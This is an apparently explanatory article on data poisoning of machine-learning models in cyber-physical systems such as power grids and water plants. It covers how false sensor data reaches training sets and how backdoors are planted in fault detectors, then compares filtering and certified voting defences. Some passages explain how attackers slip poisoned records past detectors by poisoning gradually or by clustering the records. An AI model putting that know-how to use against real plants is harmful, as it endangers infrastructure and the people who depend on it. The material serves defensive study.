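# Detecting manipulated training data in cyber-physical systems: computing cost and the assumption that little of the data is malicious

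## How models that learn from sensors can be attacked

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that networked computers measure with sensors and control with actuators, such as pumps, valves and switches. Examples include power grids, water plants, factories and self-driving cars. Many of these systems now rely on machine-learning models trained on past data, often from the system's own sensors. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes or adds training data so that the resulting model serves the attacker. Defenders would like to find the poisoned data before training, but many of the proposed methods need a lot of computation or work only when little of the data is malicious.

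The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards institute NIST, includes timing in its definition of these systems. Their functions are time-sensitive, so a correct answer that comes late can still be a failure. *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (Olowononi, Rawat and Liu, 2021) uses feedback to distinguish them from the Internet of Things, the wider world of connected devices. A connected thermometer reports a temperature, while a cyber-physical system uses the temperature to turn a heater up or down, which changes the next reading. A false reading can therefore have physical effects that show up in later data.

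### Where the learned models sit

Engineers usually arrange industrial computers in layers, from the equipment on the plant floor up to the company's offices. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, gives examples of the role of AI in each layer. Sensors and actuators at the bottom produce the training data. Some local controllers above them run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Supervisory computers use models to spot early signs of equipment trouble, and site-wide systems predict maintenance needs from the historian, a database of past readings. Large language models mostly run on the business networks at the top. False sensor data therefore mainly threatens small predictive models.

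An anomaly detector learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alert when readings depart from it. A load forecast predicts how much electricity customers will draw, and related models predict supply. A fault locator works out which part of a grid or machine has failed. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a survey of the threat to power grids, describes an attack on the environmental data used to predict a power plant's output, as well as attacks on models that detect electricity theft from meter readings.

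Other models help control the system. Agah (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, studied learned substitutes for optimal power flow, the calculation that sets generator outputs to minimize cost within the grid's limits. Grid operators have less time to decide as weather-dependent generation grows, so a fast substitute is attractive. Engineers can also compute a controller directly from recorded measurements, without first modeling the physics. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) examines attacks that falsify these measurements. The resulting controller can make the plant unstable, and the attack is hard to detect because the false measurements still match a course the system could have followed.

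Deployed systems often combine several models. According to *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), an attacker with limited influence over individual models can still plan manipulations that serve a goal for the whole system. Testing each model separately could miss such an attack.

### The path from a sensor to the training set

An attacker can interfere with a sensor reading, such as the water level in a tank, before it leaves the sensor. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) lists several ways to do this: replace the sensor, reprogram it, influence it from outside, or send false values over its cable or wireless connection.

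The reading then goes to a computer at the site. In a factory, this is usually a programmable logic controller, which runs the control loop. In a sensor network, it may be a gateway, which collects the readings from one site and forwards them. An attacker who controls this computer can rewrite every reading that passes through it. Industrial equipment often uses old communication protocols that lack modern security features, so the receiving computer may be unable to check who sent a value.

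The reading travels from the site to a control centre, where operators see it on a screen and the historian stores it. An attacker with access to the historian can change old readings as well as new ones. Other companies may also hold the data, since NIST points out that third parties own some of the brokers and aggregators that pass it along. CISA advises operators to find out where their training data is stored and who can modify it.

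A program then turns the stored readings into training records by selecting a period, filling gaps, rescaling the numbers and perhaps attaching labels such as "fault" or "normal". An attacker at this stage can leave every reading intact and change only the labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on learned models (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also covers attackers who control the training code or the model's parameters. Outsourcing makes such control easier to get. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which a user with little computing power hands all of the training to an outside company and receives a finished model. In that case, checking the training data would not reveal what the company did with it.

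Attackers can still manipulate training data after the first model goes into service, because operators have to retrain it. Machines wear, raw materials vary and production changes, so the data drifts away from what the model learned. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same test plant. The drift between them was large enough to make a detector trained on the older data useless. Periodic retraining solves this problem, but it also lets an attacker who controls a sensor influence later models through the data they are trained on.

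### Poisoning and attacks on a finished model

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training and changes the model. Evasion happens after training, when an attacker changes an input so that the model gives a wrong answer. The model behaves as before once the false input stops, whereas a poisoned model stays faulty until someone retrains it on clean data.

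Power engineers use the term "false data injection" for altering sensor readings while the system runs. Much of the research on it concerns state estimation, in which a control centre calculates the grid's current condition from meter readings and a mathematical model of the grid. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (2023) notes that some attacks evade bad-data checks and distort the estimate, which can disrupt pricing and energy distribution. State estimation does not need a learned model, so false data injection can do harm even where there is no training data to poison. *Data Poisoning* found that the terms "false data injection" and "data poisoning" overlap somewhat in the research, and that "data poisoning" is more specific to machine learning.

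A single false reading can both inject false data and poison training data. Suppose an attacker injects a low water level reading when the tank is nearly full. The controller keeps pumping and the tank overflows. If the historian stores the reading and the detector later trains on it, the reading also poisons the detector's training data.

A large lie will normally trigger an alert, and a careful operator keeps readings that triggered alerts out of the training set. The attacker therefore has to move slowly. The detector that Kravchik and colleagues attacked was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of signals and then reconstructs it. At each time step *k* the detector takes the largest gap between any measured signal *y* and its reconstruction *ŷ*:

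*r*ₖ = maxᵢ |*y*ₖ,ᵢ − *ŷ*ₖ,ᵢ|

The detector raises an alert only if every *r*ₖ in a short window is above a threshold *τ*, so brief spikes do not cause false alarms. The attacker looks for false readings that keep *r*ₖ below *τ* and that, after the model is retrained on them, also keep it below *τ* during the planned attack. *r*ₖ must also stay below *τ* for normal readings, since a burst of false alarms would reveal the attack.

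In a hypothetical example, a detector expects a level of 50% and tolerates a gap of 3 points. A report of 20% raises an alert, but a report of 47% does not and is stored for retraining. If retraining on such reports lowers the expected level to 49%, a report of 46% will pass in the next round. The attacker continues until the detector accepts the false level that the real attack needs. This does not always succeed. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that a detector withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in a water-treatment dataset.

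Cinà and colleagues sort data poisoning into three kinds by its effect. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse in general, for example by causing so many false alarms that operators start to ignore them. Targeted poisoning causes errors on particular inputs, such as the readings of one planned attack. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger.

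Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a backdoor into a fault detector for a simulated power grid. They used a small neural network to slightly alter some of the fault-free training samples, and the model learned to associate the changes with the absence of faults. The samples kept their correct label, "no fault", so checking the labels would not have revealed the attack. When the researchers made the same kind of change to readings from a faulty grid, the model tended to report no fault. The attack worked with 10% of the training samples altered. On clean data the poisoned model had an average accuracy of 0.84, against 0.87 for an unpoisoned one, a difference that an operator could easily attribute to chance.

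To use a backdoor, an attacker must place the trigger in the training data and again in the live readings. An attacker who has captured a sensor can do both. Even so, *Defense against Joint Poison and Evasion Attacks* (2024) found very little research on defending power systems against poisoning and evasion together.

### Counting the malicious share

Defences usually come with a condition on how much of the data is malicious, and the figure depends on what one counts. For example, a company might have 40 sites, each with one gateway and 25 sensors. If each of the 1,000 sensors contributes 100 training records, there are 100,000 records in total.

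| What the attacker controls | Records | Share of all records | Share within an affected site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 0.1% | 4% |
| One site's gateway | 2,500 | 2.5% | 100% |
| The gateways of 20 sites | 50,000 | 50% | 100% |
| The central store | up to 100,000 | up to 100% | up to 100% |

An attacker who captures one gateway controls every record from that site, which is 2.5% of the company's records. That share is small for a model of what all 40 sites have in common, but a model of what is normal at the captured site has no honest data left for comparison.

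The attacker controls 2.5% of both the records and the sources here only because every sensor sends the same number of records. If the captured gateway sends 1,000 records per sensor instead of 100, the attacker has 25,000 of 122,500 records, or about 20%, while still controlling one site in 40. A company can prevent this by capping the number of records it accepts from each site.

The attacker's share of a single class can be even larger. Suppose only 1,000 of the original 100,000 records show a fault, and 500 of those come from the captured site because its pumps are old. The attacker then controls 2.5% of all records but half of the fault records the model will learn from.

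### How much false data an estimate can withstand

Statisticians measure a method's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of malicious data that lets an attacker make the method's error arbitrarily large. The average and the median are the standard examples. Suppose all 25 sensors at one site measure the same temperature, and the true value is 50 degrees.

Changing one of the 25 readings by an amount *d* moves their mean by *d*/25. If one sensor reports 300 degrees and the others report 50, the mean is 60. If it reports 25,050 degrees, the mean is 1,050. One bad reading can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, however many honest readings there are. The breakdown point is therefore 1/*n* for *n* readings, and it approaches zero as *n* grows. If the system rejects readings above 100 degrees as impossible, one false sensor can raise the mean only to 52, though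 five can still raise it to 60.

The median is the middle value, here the 13th of the 25 readings in order of size. Suppose 12 sensors are malicious and all report a million degrees. The 13 honest readings are the 13 smallest, so the median is the highest honest reading. As long as fewer than half of the readings are malicious, the median stays within the range of the honest ones. With 13 malicious sensors, the attacker can set the median to anything, so its breakdown point is about one half.

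Malicious sensors can distort the median even when their share is below the breakdown point. If the honest readings run from 48 to 53 degrees, 12 malicious sensors can hold the median at 53. An error of that size may be enough for an attacker who plans to repeat it at every retraining.

No method that uses only the data can reliably estimate the true value when an attacker controls half or more of the sites. Suppose the true temperature is the same at all 40 sites, but 20 report about 50 degrees and the other 20 report about 70. The true value could be 50, with the second group manipulated, or 70, with the first group manipulated. If the manipulated readings imitate real ones well enough, the 100,000 records are identical in both cases. A method that has only these records must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong by at least 10 degrees in one of them. The attacker can make this error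 as large as desired by widening the gap between the groups. Choosing an answer at random does not help, because the odds of each answer would also be the same in both cases. An attacker who controls more than half of the sites can create the same tie by leaving some of their readings unaltered.

The tie disappears if the defender knows something that is not in the records, such as a reading from one thermometer that the attacker could not have reached. The limit of one half also applies only when honest sites agree with one another, and it is lower when they differ.

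### Two difficulties and three positions

One difficulty in defending these systems is the computing power needed to check the training data. Kravchik and colleagues note that devices at the edge of industrial networks have limited computing power and must meet hard deadlines, and CISA adds that many plants rely on older equipment. A check that a data centre could run overnight may be impossible on a gateway, and it has to be repeated each time the model is retrained.

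The other difficulty is the assumption that only a small share of the data is malicious. Sensors at one site often share a location, protection and a supplier, as Kravchik and colleagues point out, so an attacker who can reach one may be able to reach them all. If 20 of the 40 gateways run the same software, a single flaw in it could let an attacker manipulate half of the records. The assumption is reasonable if attackers must capture sensors one at a time.

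Researchers take three broad approaches to malicious training data. Some try to identify the malicious minority and remove it before training. Others leave it in place and use training methods that limit how much any small group of records or sites can affect the result. A third group argues that the defender needs something the attacker cannot alter, such as a protected sensor or a secure record of where each reading came from, and should check the rest of the data against it.

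## The case for filtering out a malicious minority

Sanitisation means removing suspicious records from a dataset before training a model on it. The argument for it rests on two assumptions. The first is that most of the data is genuine, because attackers usually have to compromise sensors or gateways one by one and cannot reach them all. The second is that malicious records must differ from genuine ones to do harm, because records that closely resemble genuine data would barely change the model. If both assumptions hold, a defender can learn what normal data looks like from the genuine majority and search for records that differ from it.

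The argument is easiest to judge when all the data is in one place. Suppose the company with 40 sites pools its 100,000 records in one store, and the attacker controls some of the sensors but cannot tamper with the store.

In their paper on *TraceGuard*, a filter for collections of captioned images, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that a small set of malicious records must have a strong combined influence on training, or the much larger honest set will outweigh it. An attacker can make each record look ordinary without weakening the attack, but the records together must still have that influence.

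A defender also does not have to find every malicious record. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that false records whose errors go in random directions largely cancel out. A filter can leave those in place and look only for records that push the result in the same direction.

Filtering also works well against attackers who do not expect it. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested a filter on existing attacks designed to do as much damage as possible. The malicious records lay far from the genuine ones, so removing outliers greatly reduced the damage. Changing only the labels of some records did less damage to an unprotected model, but those records were much harder to detect.

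### Scoring records one at a time

Most filters follow a procedure that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) set out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The defender scores each record by how unusual it is, discards the highest-scoring records in each class (the top 5%, for example) and trains on the rest. Filters differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

One option is the distance to the class centre. The defender averages all records with the same label, such as "normal" or "fault", and measures how far each record *x* with label *y* lies from the average *μ* for its class:

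*s*(*x*, *y*) = ‖*x* − *μ*ᵧ‖

A variant called the slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, since differences in other directions matter less for telling the classes apart. Both versions need the malicious share of each class to be small, because the defender calculates the centres from data that includes the malicious records. If many records in a class are malicious, the centre moves towards them and they are no longer far from it.

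A nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance from each record to, say, its fifth-closest neighbour, and removes records for which that distance is large. It can catch isolated false records because honest records usually have similar records nearby. The filter can fail even when the malicious share is tiny. If six malicious records among 100,000 are placed close together, each has five near neighbours, so all six pass.

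Training loss, a measure of how badly a model fits a record, can also serve as the score. The defender trains a model on all the records and discards those the model fits worst. This works if honest records dominate the training, so that the model fits them better than the malicious ones. TRIM, a version for models that predict a number, repeatedly selects the records with the lowest loss and retrains on them. To choose how many records to keep, the defender must estimate how many are malicious. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, note that most defences for such models assume the defender knows how many records are malicious, which is unrealistic.

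*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) presents a filter that automatically estimates how many records to discard. It trains a classifier on all the data and uses it to calculate the probability of each record's label. A record labelled "normal" gets a low probability if the classifier rates it as almost certainly a fault. The filter sorts the records by this probability, finds the point where the values rise most steeply and discards everything below it. It then retrains and filters again until the result settles. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this works because a significant majority of the data is unpoisoned.

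The filter was tested on seven small datasets in which up to 10% of the records were malicious. At 10%, it missed about a fifth of the malicious records, or 2.2% of all records, and wrongly discarded honest records amounting to 1.6% of the dataset. Filtering still raised the models' average accuracy from 89% to 94%, close to the 96% of models trained on clean data.

However, both attacks in these tests gave records wrong labels, which is what the filter is designed to detect. The backdoor that Jean and Kuniyilh built into a fault detector left every label correct, so such a filter might well miss it. Müller and colleagues also expect their method to do worse when some classes are much smaller than others, as is usual with fault data.

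All of these filters can fail badly once most of the records are malicious. Suppose a filter checks the site whose 25 sensors measure the same temperature, and discards any reading more than 3 degrees from the median. The honest sensors report about 50 degrees and the malicious ones report 60. With 12 malicious sensors, the filter removes all 12 false readings, but with 13, the median is 60 and the filter removes all 12 honest readings.

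The filter then makes the average less accurate. The average of the 25 unfiltered readings is 55.2 degrees, an error of 5.2 degrees. After filtering, it is 60 degrees, an error of 10. The attacker needs only 1.3% of the company's records to do this.

### Why many measurements make outliers harder to see

A record often contains many measurements, which makes simple filters less effective. Suppose each record holds readings of 100 quantities that vary independently, and the company has rescaled them so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in honest data. Most readings in an honest record are slightly off the average, and these small deviations add up. By Pythagoras's theorem, the typical distance of an honest record from the centre is √100, or 10.

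Suppose an attacker who controls 5% of the records sets all 100 readings in each of them to 1. None of these readings is unusual by itself, and each malicious record lies 10 from the centre, just like a typical honest one, so a filter based on distance cannot tell them apart. But the malicious deviations all go the same way, so they don't cancel out as the honest ones do. They raise the average of every reading by 0.05, which moves the average record by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

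Using the median of each reading instead of the average does not help, because the median protects against extreme values and the attacker's values are not extreme. In this example, each median moves by about 0.07, and the combined error over 100 readings is about 0.66, slightly worse than for the average. With 10,000 readings per record, the same attack would cause an error of about 6.6.

More generally, the error of this method can grow in proportion to *ε*√*d*, where *ε* is the malicious share of records and *d* is the number of measured quantities. Diakonikolas and Kane show the same for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records. Tukey's median avoids the growth with *d* by considering every possible direction, but it is impractical to compute exactly when there are many quantities.

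### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

A filter that *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced offers a practical solution. It looks for the direction in which the malicious records act together. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why they must leave a trace there. If a share *ε* of the records moves the average by *δ* in some direction, those records must lie at least *δ*/*ε* from the true average in that direction, on average. Variance is the average squared distance, so they add at least this much to it:

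*ε* × (*δ*/*ε*)² = *δ*²/*ε*

The table applies this to an attacker who wants to move the average by 0.5, when honest data has a variance of 1 in every direction.

| Malicious share of records | Average distance needed | Variance added |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 25 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 |
| 25% | 2 | 1 |

The clearest mathematical support for filtering is that an attacker who controls fewer records needs more extreme values to do the same damage. The method therefore depends on a small malicious share, because an attacker with 25% of the records can do that damage with values that many honest records also reach.

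The filter works as follows:

1. Calculate the average record and find the direction in which the records vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest data would produce, stop and use the average.
3. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the records with the highest scores, using a partly random cut-off, and return to step 1.

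In the example with 100 readings, the malicious records raise the variance along their shared direction from 1 to 5.7. They lie about 9.5 from the average in that direction, while very few honest records lie more than 4 from it. The filter can therefore remove records whose overall distance from the average looked normal.

Filtering will usually remove some honest records too. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, under certain conditions, it removes at least as many malicious records as honest ones on average. The remaining error then depends on the malicious share *ε* but not on the number of measured quantities. If the defender knows only that the honest variance is at most *σ*² in every direction, the error is proportional to *σ*√*ε*, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Collecting more data does not remove this error if the malicious share stays the same.

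The proofs hold only if the malicious share is below some small constant and the defender knows how much honest data varies. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a direct implementation of the original algorithm was so conservative that it removed no outliers in many realistic cases. After the researchers adjusted it, its error stayed almost constant as the number of dimensions grew into the hundreds, while the error of every earlier method they tested increased.

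*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) extended the method from averages to trained models. Sever first trains a model on all the data. It then calculates each record's gradient, which describes how that record influences the model's parameters. Records that mislead the model must have large gradients in a shared direction, so Sever finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the records with the most extreme gradients along it and trains again.

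The researchers tested Sever with malicious records equal to between 0.5% and 10% of the clean data. On a drug-design dataset with 10% malicious records added, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 without poisoning. However, they decided how many records to remove using the true share of malicious records, which a real defender would have to guess.

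Sever also relies on honest gradients having no direction of unusually large variance. The Sever paper notes that real data often has a few such directions. Industrial data seems especially likely to have them, since a change in production can alter temperature, pressure and flow together. A defender who ignored this could remove honest records from periods of high demand.

### Limits on the damage that can pass a filter

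Tests against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated approximate limits on the damage that any attack could do to a model trained on filtered data. They considered an attacker who can add any records that pass the filter, up to a given number. The worst-case loss *M* then satisfies:

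*M* ≤ min over *θ* of [ *L*(*θ*) + *ε* × max over (*x*, *y*) in *F* of *ℓ*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *L*(*θ*) for its average loss on clean data. *F* is the set of records that would pass the filter, *ℓ* is the loss on one such record, and *ε* is the ratio of malicious records to clean ones.

The limit holds because training selects the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and malicious records together. Suppose some model does well on the clean data and not too badly even on the worst record that the filter lets through. The trained model's total loss cannot be higher than that model's total loss, so its loss on the clean data, which is only part of its total, cannot be higher than that either. The limit assumes that the model performs about as well on new data as on the clean training data and that the filter does not discard important honest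 records. The defender also needs clean data to calculate the limit, so it is a tool for comparing filters at the design stage.

The results varied greatly between datasets. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender an ideal filter that knew the true class centres. They trained models to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and pictures of dogs from pictures of fish. Even when they added malicious records equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%. The calculated limits on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals.

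The same ideal filter did much worse on IMDB film reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative. Adding malicious records equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Each review had 89,527 possible word counts, most of them irrelevant, and the class centres were close together. This left the attacker many ways to distort the model while staying within the permitted distance.

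Real defenders have to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain malicious records. For the digits and animals, the limits remained low when the added records were no more than 5% of the clean data. At 30%, the attack shifted the estimated centres enough that the filter accepted records the ideal filter would have rejected. The error reached 40% for the digits and 22% for the animals, compared with about 1% for each without an attack.

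These results suggest that filtering suits models with a modest number of relevant measurements and clearly separated classes. A fault detector that uses a few well-chosen signals might fit, but one that uses every signal in a plant could be closer to the IMDB case.

### Coordinated attacks and the replies to them

Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to pass several common filters. Four of the filters were based on class centres, the slab, nearest neighbours and training loss. A fifth assumed that honest records follow a few main patterns and removed those that did not. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. Malicious records equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 3% to 24% for a spam detector trained on emails from the company Enron, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. Attacks from earlier research failed against the same filters.

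The new attacks succeeded partly because they placed malicious records close together. Such records have near neighbours, so they pass a nearest-neighbour filter. They can also become one of the main patterns in the data. A model that fits one of them also fits the rest, which reduces the training loss on the whole group. Filters that look for isolated anomalies are therefore poorly suited to detecting records that an attacker has planned as a group.

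Grouping malicious records does not get them past filters based on class centres, because a small group hardly moves the centre. To attack these filters, Koh and colleagues searched within the permitted distance for the positions that would do the most damage. They also proved that for common two-class linear models, an attacker can achieve the effect of any set of malicious records with two distinct ones, one in each class, repeated as needed, so grouping the records does not weaken the attack. Removing exact duplicates would not solve the problem, since an attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

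These attacks assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. Someone who has captured a few sensors would usually know less. When the defender used a training method the attacker had not planned for, the filter based on training loss greatly reduced the damage, but the attacks still worked against the other filters.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the same spam data using this type of attack. With malicious records equal to 1% of the clean data, its worst error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences. At 3%, its worst error rose to 13.5%. The model had initially classified some malicious records correctly, so they had no influence on it and Sever could not detect them until it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused the increase.

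Later attacks also reduced Sever's advantage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied regression models, which predict a number such as energy use. Their attacker chooses records that maximize this quantity:

*α* × (model error) − (1 − *α*) × (risk of detection)

With *α* = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. With lower values, the malicious records stay closer to the honest data. The researchers tested Sever, TRIM and a standard robust regression method on four datasets, including one on the energy use of household appliances. Even with *α* = 1, some defences helped only when the share of malicious records was low, for example below 15%. With *α* = 0.1, most defences made the model's predictions worse than having no defence. In one illustration, TRIM discarded several honest records and none of the malicious ones.

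The stealthier attacks did less damage per record, so an attacker would need more records to achieve the same effect. Filtering therefore helps even when it does not detect an attack, as long as extra records are hard to obtain.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also proposed BayesClean, a filter that uses a regression model to give an uncertainty range with each prediction. It rejects records according to where they fall within that range, and does not need an estimate of the malicious share. It improved on earlier defences when the attacks were stealthy and the malicious records numerous, but it still has to learn what normal data looks like from the data it is checking.

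### False alarms

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when malicious records are rare. Suppose 1% of the company's 100,000 records are malicious, and a filter flags 90% of the malicious records and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 900 malicious records and 4,950 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged records are malicious.

If 10% of the records were malicious, the same filter would flag 9,000 malicious records and 4,500 honest ones, so two-thirds of the flagged records would be malicious. Filters work best when the malicious share is small, but most of the records they discard are then honest.

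The filter may still be worth using. In the 1% case, it leaves 100 malicious records among 94,150, which reduces the malicious share from 1% to about 0.1%. Losing 5% of the honest data would do little harm if the discarded records were typical, but filters discard unusual ones. Suppose 1,000 of the honest records show real faults and the filter flags half of them. Those 500 records would make up only about a tenth of the false alarms, but the model would lose half of its examples of faults.

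Recent filters have similar false-alarm rates. Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 combinations of attacks and models. On average, it removed 98.4% of the malicious examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, without being given the malicious share. It compares each example with the rest of the collection on several measures, such as whether images with similar captions also look alike, and removes examples that rank as suspicious on several of them. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack had almost no effect on a model trained on the filtered data. TraceGuard failed against some attacks that the researchers designed with full knowledge of it, and it also discarded data from collections that contained no malicious examples. The researchers did not test it on sensor readings.

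*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter for voice commands. In most tests, it removed more than 98% of the malicious recordings, and it never removed more than 8% of the harmless ones. However, a few dozen malicious recordings were enough to make the backdoor much more effective, and in one set of tests the filter removed 99% of the malicious recordings but left 54. For this kind of attack, the number of malicious records left can matter more than the percentage removed, so the 100 left in the company's data could be too many.

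The company could ask reviewers to check the 5,850 flagged records and restore the honest ones, but the reviewers might not recognize the malicious ones either. *SAGE* (2026) reports that 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the malicious examples whose labels were correct.

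## The case for limiting the damage without finding the malicious data

A defender can also leave malicious records in the dataset and train the model so that a small number of them cannot change its predictions. Filters struggle when an attacker makes malicious records look legitimate, but this kind of training can still work. If it ensures that 50 records cannot change a prediction, that holds whatever the records contain.

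A certificate is a proof that one prediction will stay the same as long as at most a stated number of training records are malicious. The limits that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated for filters apply to a model's average loss, so an attack that changes only the prediction for one input the attacker has chosen could stay within them. A certificate can cover that input, and it holds against every attack that uses at most the stated number of malicious records, including attacks not yet invented.

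### Voting among models trained on separate records

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the first certificate for attackers who can add or remove records of any kind. Their method works as follows:

1. Assign each record to one of *k* separate groups by a fixed rule.
2. Train one model on each group, using no records from the other groups.
3. Give each new input to all *k* models and return the class with the most votes.

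For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided the sum by *k* and used the remainder as the group number. A record's group number must depend only on the record itself. If the company with 40 sites instead assigned its records to the groups in turn, one inserted record would push every later record into the next group and could change almost every model. The same records must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the records in each group and fixed the random numbers used in training.

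The certificate follows from counting votes. An inserted record lands in one group, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the number of inserted records that the prediction can tolerate is

*ρ* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

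The brackets mean rounding down. A fixed order of the classes settles ties, and *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the company divides its 100,000 records into 200 groups of 500, and 150 models classify a new reading as "normal" while 50 classify it as a "fault". Inserting 49 malicious records can narrow the vote to 101 to 99 at worst, and inserting 50 can tie it. The prediction tolerates 50 malicious records if "normal" wins ties and 49 if it does not, or about 0.05% of the data. Even a unanimous vote would tolerate only 99 or 100.

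Levine and Feizi count an altered record as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because its new content may put it in a different group. The same vote therefore tolerates only 24 or 25 altered records. The company could restore the higher figure by assigning records to groups by sensor and time instead of content, provided the attacker cannot change the recorded sensor or time.

The company does not need clean data to calculate the certificate. If the votes on its present data are 150 to 50, every dataset that differs by at most 49 insertions or removals gives the same prediction. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made at most 49 changes. The company still has to judge whether the attacker could have made more.

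The certificate also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger would not fool the models if none of their training data were poisoned.

Using more groups gives more votes but leaves fewer records for each model. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which the method could still guarantee a correct answer for half of the test images.

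| Images | Training set | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
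| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

On the digits, models that were wrong half the time still produced an accurate vote. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are harder to tell apart, going from 50 groups to 250 reduced both accuracy and protection. The method tolerated changes amounting to 0.8% of the digits but only 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images.

The figures are much higher if the attacker can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every model can learn general features from all of them without their labels. Each model needs its own group only for the labels. Levine and Feizi's version for this case tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10. It tolerated 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007 on the easy task of telling 1s from 7s. This could help a company whose sensors are secure but whose fault labels come from an outside contractor.

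These certificates treat each prediction separately, and an attacker might need different malicious records to change each one. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions one set of malicious records could change at once.

### Bagging and Finite Aggregation

Bagging is an older method that trains each model on a random sample of the data and then takes a vote among the models. A record can appear in several samples. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging has a certificate too. On the handwritten digits, they guaranteed correct answers for 91.1% of test images when an attacker changed 100 training records.

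A bagging certificate depends on how the models would vote across all possible samples. A defender usually has to estimate this from a limited number of samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) compared published results in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* and found that bagging certificates also tend to be weaker than those from Deep Partition Aggregation. With 10 malicious images in CIFAR-10, Deep Partition Aggregation guaranteed correct answers for more than 46% of test images, while bagging and a similar method guaranteed fewer than 40%. Chen and colleagues improved bagging by replacing the random draw with a fixed rule that limits how many models each record can help train.

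Wang and colleagues proposed Finite Aggregation, which also uses each record several times but without random selection. It splits the data into smaller groups and copies each group into several training sets. The company might make 800 groups of 125 records and train 800 models, each on four groups. Each model still trains on 500 records, and each malicious record reaches four of the 800 models, the same proportion as one in 200.

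The certificate improves because the defender can check how those four models vote. If two already vote for the runner-up, a malicious record in that group can switch only the other two. The attacker would prefer groups whose four models all vote for the winner, but there may not be enough such groups. Finite Aggregation raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer by up to 3.05 percentage points on the digits, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. It did not reduce accuracy, but it requires several times as many models.

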